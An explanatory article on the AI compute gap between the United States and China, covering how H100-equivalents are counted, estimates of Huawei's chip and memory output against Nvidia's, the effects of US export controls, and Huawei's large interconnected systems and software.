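# Will China match the United States in AI compute?

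## How national AI compute is counted, and where the two countries stand

AI compute is the computing power of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has far more of it than any other country, and China comes second. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted Chinese buyers' access to both the chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, have been developing substitutes.

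Some analysts expect the American lead in AI compute to last because China cannot make enough good chips, while others expect China's chip industry to close the gap. Still others think the outcome depends mostly on the US government, which decides how many American chips China may buy and whether Chinese companies may keep renting chips in other countries. Part of the disagreement is about how to count compute. Depending on the measure, China has between a twenty-fifth and a sixth as much as the United States.

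The gap in compute also differs from the gap in models. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months, with roughly seven times the compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the two gaps can coexist because export controls do more damage to a whole ecosystem than to any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one good model, then not have enough when millions of people want to use it.

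### What an AI chip is made of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which usually holds several dies. In the finished device, a logic die does the arithmetic, and adjacent stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold data and feed it to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring, and the whole assembly is called the package. A single logic die can cover only about 850 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, so designers who want more computing power in one package put logic dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

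Such a chip's speed is limited both by how many operations the logic die can do each second and by how many bytes the memory can deliver to it each second. When a model processes a user's prompt, the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so arithmetic speed is the limit. When the model generates its answer, the chip fetches the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) over and over, and the logic die spends much of its time waiting for memory. Two chips can therefore differ much more on one measure than on the other. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300, but half its memory bandwidth.

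The US government has restricted these parts in turn. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export controls, began requiring licenses for advanced chipmaking tools and for AI chips above certain levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed but less network bandwidth. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM.

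### The H100-equivalent

Since chips differ so much, a count of chips says little about compute. Most analysts convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the usual definition:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

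"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers a chip calculates with; chips work faster on less precise numbers. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as about 0.76 H100e.

These ratings come from a specification sheet and leave out memory, networking and software, so they can either overstate or understate China's compute. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. At 15% of an H100 each, they add up to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving models to users. If so, the H100e count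 understates the chips' capacity for that work by a factor of more than six.

For Huawei's own chips, by contrast, the rating probably overstates usable performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and software largely determines how much of a chip's rated speed a developer gets.

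In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a better measure, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The national estimates below are still in H100e.

### Production, stock and access

Annual production is the compute in the chips made in one year. Installed stock is the compute in all the chips that a country's companies own on a given date. Accessible compute is that stock plus the compute they rent from data centers, including those abroad.

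China looks weakest on production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

China does somewhat better on installed stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and finds that their share has fallen over time. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

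Counting accessible compute gives the highest figure for China. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which is 14% of a world total of about 20 million. If American companies can use nearly all the rest, they have access to about six times as much compute as Chinese companies.

The 5% and 14% estimates rest largely on the same data but differ in which chips they include. ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips and 700,000 from Huawei. Together these make 1.16 million, or just under 6% of the world total, and correspond roughly to what Epoch AI means by "China". ChinaTalk's total for the compute China can access also includes 200,000 from Huawei's Chinese competitors, 450,000 from smuggled chips and just over a million from rented ones. More than half of that total therefore comes from smuggled and rented chips, for which the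 evidence is poorest, and the article claims confidence in its total only to within an order of magnitude. Nick Corvino, working separately for the same publication, also got about 2.8 million by estimating what it takes to train and serve China's models. The agreement is encouraging, but with errors this wide on both sides, some of it may be luck.

American developers also rent compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e (90% range 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic about 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Their combined compute use roughly equaled the median estimate for all of China.

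Epoch AI released newer figures in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production data. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The customs data track where chips are, while the 5% figure tracks who owns them, so the difference between the two figures doesn't mean that China's share doubled during 2026. An American company's data center in Europe, for example, counts toward the US share by ownership but not by location.

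A country that falls behind in new chips soon loses share of the total stock too, because most of the stock is recent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips from the latest twelve months make up about 60% of all the computing power sold to date (1 − 1/2.5).

Many comparisons, like Somala and Bye's, use Huawei and Nvidia as imperfect proxies for the two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, so some of its output never reaches an American company. The comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Google's came to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and shipments reached 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output this year. In China, ChinaTalk credits Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e) and Cambricon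 with 170,000 (44,000 H100e), followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and several smaller firms. Huawei's domestic rivals together add a little under 30% to its total. These omissions roughly offset each other in the ratio, so the main remaining distortion is Nvidia's foreign sales, which make the American lead look larger than it is.

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own figures in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second). The industry ministry put the total at 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*). In April 2026, a vice minister announced that it had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*).

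Converting these totals to H100e requires an assumption about number format, because an H100 does just under 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and half as many at 16. CGTN (2026) labels the later total, 1,882 exaflops, as 16-bit, which makes it about 1.9 million H100e. The 2025 total is about 800,000 H100e if it is also 16-bit. If the ministry was instead adding up 8-bit ratings, both results would halve.

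The ministry's figure of 1.9 million is close to the sum of ChinaTalk's categories for chips inside China, about 1.8 million, but it is unclear which chips the ministry includes or how many of them are running. The growth is also hard to explain, because the two totals imply that China added 1.1 million H100e in nine months, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 880,000 in the whole of 2026. Imports, smuggled chips, other Chinese makers or a change in what officials count could account for some of the difference.

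Comparisons with other public lists are worse. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) gets its ratio by dividing the official total by China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Owners choose whether to submit machines to that list, and it ranks them on 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower than 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the ratio probably comes from that mismatch. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that another official number, 300 exaflops by 2025, was a target for a national network that pools computing power. It was never a count of all the compute in the country.

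### One data center seen from above

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the scale of a leading Chinese site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They excluded one of the three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapor above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested which of the other buildings were running. They then matched each building's power to the Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened.

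The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, even though analysts have examined this site closely, which suggests that national totals are also quite uncertain. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

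Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus's computers at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, and projects growth to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. The current figures work out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI's fleet, which drew 1.9 gigawatts for some 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Huawei's older chips need roughly twice the electricity for the same rated performance.

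The official total of 1.9 million H100e also looks odd given the size of Horinger. It would take 23 such campuses to reach that total, but Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in their search of China's main data center hubs. Either most of China's compute is scattered over much smaller sites, where it is harder to use for one large training run, or a good part of the official capacity does not consist of working modern AI chips.

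## The case that the US lead will last

Whether China can fill many more data centers like Horinger depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make and how powerful they are. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in December 2025, argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia on both counts. In September 2026 Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion from a more detailed model.

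Both start from the fact that a company's compute output is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the power of each chip. US export controls hold down both numbers for Huawei. Controls on high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips it can finish, and controls on chipmaking tools limit how much computing power its suppliers can fit on each one. Nvidia faces neither limit and keeps improving, so Huawei can fall further behind even if its output grows quickly.

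McGuire wrote just after the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, a decision driven partly by concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire took Huawei's numbers as evidence that the controls were working. McGuire also noted that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones, but attributed this to the Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips, so it isn't really separate evidence.

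### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 2026 output, about 4% of Nvidia's, rests on an estimate of 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100e, or about 0.59 each. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100e, or about 3.9 each. Nvidia's advantage in total compute is therefore

$$\frac{5.9\text{ million}}{1.5\text{ million}} \times \frac{3.9}{0.59} \approx 3.9 \times 6.6 \approx 26$$

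Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

To get to 1.5 million, Epoch AI worked out how much memory of each kind Huawei could obtain and which chips that memory would fit:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
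| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column shows each count multiplied by the chip's rating, 0.76 H100e for the 910C and about 0.5 for both versions of the 950. Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the total but provide about two-fifths of the compute, because the older 910C is more powerful than the 950.

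The 950PR's memory delivers only half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Bandwidth matters less for processing prompts, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that work and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers. The 750,000 figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, is a reported production target, not a count of finished chips.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. But Tom's Hardware reports $12 billion in revenue, which would be only $8,000 per chip at that volume. Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card by September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Much cheaper 950PRs and chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centers could explain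 some of the difference, but Huawei may also be selling fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Until now, Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's logic dies, also made more than 2.9 million for Huawei in violation of export controls. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two dies each. Chinese buyers also acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the few weeks between the announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect.

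Epoch AI estimates how much of this HBM was left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, but about a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, so each working chip uses up ten. The older 910B needs half as many. Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, which would have taken 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's use of smuggled HBM in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in the table. It acknowledges that the smuggling estimate is speculative. The estimate is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, converted to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

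Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. After that, apart from smuggled supplies, Huawei will have to get its HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a much smaller company.

At the end of 2025, CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into dies) a month, but it used only about 5,000 of them for HBM. These estimates come from another SemiAnalysis study, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), who expect CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

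Most of what CXMT puts into HBM is also wasted. To make a stack, it has to bond eight or more memory dies on top of one another, and a crack or a bad bond can ruin the whole stack. Wang and colleagues put the yield, meaning the share that works, at about 35% for the dies and 70% for the later steps, or about 25% overall. Ordinary memory is a much better business for now, because CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from each wafer and a worldwide shortage has pushed profit margins above those on its HBM. CXMT's stock market prospectus doesn't mention HBM at all, and the forecast of 100,000 wafers assumes that the Chinese government will push the company to make more HBM.

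Reports since then suggest that production is still at an early stage. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced generation. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gave yields of 20% to 30% in late October. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, even Epoch AI's expectation that 240,000 chips will contain Chinese HBM this year may be too high.

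Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds what it can supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### How the limit moves from memory to the chip

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or the 950PR. Its output would then be nearly 200 times smaller than Nvidia's in 2026. By 2028 it would reach about 1 million H100e a year, but Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million. The gap can be split into how much working HBM each company has and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

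| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

Memory stops being most of the problem because CXMT's expansion and better yields close much of the memory gap, while Nvidia's newer chips do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Even large-scale smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would therefore leave Huawei far behind. In a scenario Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, and still makes only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

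Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because it has to make them at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes some layers several times, which is slow and produces more defects. Its best mass-production process, which is 7 nm-class, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia is using for Rubin, its newest generation, fits 224 million. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

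Defects also make it expensive for Huawei to compensate with larger dies. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area and $A$ is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die would have a yield of about 35%, and a 665 mm² die about 18%. Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in the 950 and the 910C. By using the smaller size, Huawei can get about three times as many good dies from a wafer, but each does less.

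That probably explains why the 950 in Huawei's published plans has less processing power than the 910C it follows, which McGuire found striking. McGuire suspected that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier chips. Epoch AI similarly says that many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, and that Huawei had to design the 950 for what SMIC could produce.

Nvidia's B300 is roughly seven times as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. Huawei doesn't expect to match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, until it ships the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement in Huawei's chips has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which Nvidia is also doing.

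In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule, which according to Somala and Bye aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Epoch AI's longer analysis had assumed fourfold. Part of the gain comes from redesigning the chips to work with less precise numbers, and that part wouldn't count fully in H100e. Even if it did, Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese HBM would be a little under 2% of Nvidia's, rather than about 1%.

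### McGuire's forecast and the later count

McGuire assumed a number of chips for each year rather than modeling memory supply. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles all three. Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increases production by 50% a year. Each new generation makes up 20% of Nvidia's output in its first year and 80% in its second.

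In the aggressive case, Huawei's output is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, those percentages are half as large. McGuire calculated that Huawei could multiply its chip production by a hundred by 2027 and still make less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
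| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | just under 4% |

Epoch AI's count for Huawei is halfway between McGuire's two cases, but its percentage is close to that of the aggressive case, mostly because it estimates that Nvidia makes fewer chips than McGuire assumed. McGuire had called that assumption relatively conservative. The median case therefore underestimated Huawei and overestimated Nvidia, but its percentage was off by about two percentage points.

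### How wrong the estimates could be

Analysts disagree about how many chips Huawei made in 2025. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 that year, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000. McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, though Patel and colleagues had published their figure three months earlier. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, but the similar figure in the SemiAnalysis article, 250,000 to 300,000, is the number of chips that CXMT's memory could support in 2026.

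A fourfold disagreement about the recent past is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. But it matters less for 2026 than it seems to, because Huawei was drawing on a fixed stockpile of HBM. If it made fewer 910Cs in 2025, it had more HBM left to make them with in 2026.

The SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 has had mixed results. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Their estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, and Huawei then planned half of its 2026 production around it. Huawei may find other ways around the HBM shortage that current forecasts don't include.

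It's also unclear what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI infers that it isn't HBM, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies. Huawei calls it HBM, as do Shan and Patel (2026), who tested one of the chips, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Downing notes that Huawei hasn't named a supplier. If it is HBM, 750,000 chips with 128 gigabytes each would contain about four times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from CXMT and XMC this year. The 2026 total would stay the same, but the forecast for 2028 would start from much too low a base.

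With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% measured by arithmetic. Bandwidth is arguably the fairer measure for generating answers, but Nvidia's output would still be about 32 times Huawei's. Epoch AI also found that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 might offer equal bandwidth per dollar, assuming the 950DT costs $20,000. If it costs $37,000, as China Economic Review reports, the B300 offers nearly twice as much.

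Better software wouldn't change the estimates much, because H100e already counts every chip at its full rated speed. Unlike Epoch AI, Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature. If they are right, Huawei's real output in 2026 is closer to the 4% on paper. To get above that, Huawei would have to use its chips more efficiently than Nvidia's customers use theirs. Shan and Patel also found that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, and that Huawei sells the rest in weaker versions. The average 950 may therefore fall short of Epoch AI's rating.

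Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of the number of 2026 chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, it would put Huawei's output this year at a little over 5% of Nvidia's.

The 2028 forecast also depends on the design of Rubin Ultra, which will be Nvidia's main chip that year. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory per chip, but early reports said a terabyte. If each chip needed that much and were no faster, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same memory supply, and its advantage would shrink from about 100-fold to about 25-fold.

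Nearly all of this work relies on SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers and world HBM production from SemiAnalysis, and its figure for the foreign stockpile also matches SemiAnalysis's. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be, and an error in the CXMT forecast would cause an error in the 2028 result.

That error would have to be enormous to erase the American lead. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be able to make about 500,000 wafers a month across all kinds of memory at the end of 2028. Even if CXMT used all of that capacity for HBM, five times what they forecast, and SMIC could supply enough logic dies, Huawei would make about 5% as much compute as Nvidia, or about 16% as measured by memory bandwidth.

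## The case that China will close the gap with its own chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that export controls have helped Huawei, whereas forecasts of a lasting American lead treat them as slowing it down. Before the controls, "we had about 95% market share" in China, he told the Associated Press in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and he described Nvidia's Chinese competitors as "giants". A year earlier, he said that "Export control was a failure", as quoted by Dyos (2025) in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*.

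Huang repeated the argument in written remarks to two House committees in December 2026. He said that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he also warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G" by giving Huawei a protected home market to grow in. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

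This argument holds that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, which doesn't imply that China will match American compute. Huawei could be growing faster than it would have without the controls but still no faster than Nvidia. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America should be able to get more advanced chips than any other country, and gave no date by which China might catch up.

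Huang came closer to predicting parity in April 2025, when he said "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Epoch AI disagreed that July, but thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation. Huawei's next chip with HBM, the 950DT, fell short, with half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's Rubin has nearly three times as much as the B300.

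Huawei's most ambitious target is to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, two years after TSMC plans to introduce one. When asked how Huawei's technology compares with its rivals', He Tingbo, who runs its chip business, said Huawei had found "pretty good solutions" but that she didn't know which company would move faster. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up, but probably not by 2030.

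### Whether the controls helped Huawei

Huawei is selling more chips. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows also shipped more, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44%.

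Huang has exaggerated Nvidia's losses, though. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reported that he put the share at zero in October 2025, and he repeated the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. But according to IDC, Nvidia had 34% of the market in early 2026, with 678,000 chips, more than Huawei. Huang may have excluded weaker products, or chips that reached China through other companies. Licensed H200 sales were indeed small, at less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending in July.

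It's also unclear how much US policy caused the shift. China's government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the US restricted AI chips. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller agrees with Huang that the US is building the rival it fears, but also describes Beijing steering Chinese companies away from Nvidia. By the time the Trump administration allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Ending the controls on finished chips therefore might not restore Nvidia's market in China, although the controls may be partly why Beijing wants to do without American suppliers.

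US controls on Nvidia chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, but controls on what Huawei needs to make chips, such as HBM, limit how many it can produce. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that with enough HBM for all the available logic dies, Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000.

Huawei can't currently supply many more customers. Buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for its latest chips, according to Maybank strategist Benjamin Ho, quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). More demand can raise Huawei's prices and help pay for new factories, so Huang could be right about the long run even if the controls are reducing Chinese output now.

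### More dies and more memory

The most direct way for China to catch up is to make more chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's advanced production lines (7 nm and below) would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies.

Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match new American export controls, if they match them at all, and that Chinese companies use the delay to stockpile machines.

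Ho says SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026. That figure combines advanced and older lines, so it can't confirm the SemiAnalysis forecast, but it suggests that SMIC has little idle capacity to use for Huawei's chips. Even the 5 million chips in the scenario with unlimited memory would equal only about 3.8 million H100e, a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

Memory has more room to grow. Beijing also seems to regard memory as the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will triple its total memory capacity by 2030. That would mean roughly 800,000 to a million wafers a month, depending on the starting point, compared with the 490,000 that Patel and colleagues had expected. CXMT could also devote more than 30%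 of its wafers to HBM by 2030, up from about 9% in 2026.

Epoch AI built a deliberately optimistic case for 2030 on these trends. It assumes that China's memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year, compared with 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei keeps doubling the speed of its chips each generation, which would make the Ascend 980 eight times as fast as the 950.

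Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario because Huawei hasn't published specifications for the 980.

A count of Huawei's chips alone may understate China's total. Epoch AI expects other Chinese chip designers to get 35% of CXMT's HBM by 2028. If they got the same share of all Chinese HBM in 2030 and used it as efficiently as Huawei does, they would bring the national total to about 18 to 28 million H100e. That is a substantial addition, but the total would still be less than 30% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

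### Connecting more chips

Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. An AI model that is too large for one chip has to be split across several, which then exchange data constantly. Both companies sell systems in which a very fast network links a fixed number of chips, and Huawei's are much larger:

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, TB/s | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Shipping |
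| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | Late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

The 384 chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix do about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as 72 of Nvidia's B200s. But that is more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of chips. A larger system can make better use of the chips China has, but it doesn't increase the supply.

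The link speeds aren't fully comparable either. In the CloudMatrix and the NVL72, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total. The SuperPoD's 1.0 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and data bound for a distant chip may have to pass through several congested links. Nvidia's design also has a weakness, because the speed drops about ninefold once data leaves the rack.

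The SuperPoD should do well with the many large models that consist of numerous "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and run. The chips exchange many messages, but Huawei reports that 96% of them are only two bytes long, so the capacity of each link matters less. Performance on other jobs depends heavily on whether software can keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of the whole network's speed under load.

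### Software and training

Nvidia's software for programming its chips, CUDA, is more than a decade older than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. The difference shows mainly in large training runs. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was still serving most of its output from Western chips.

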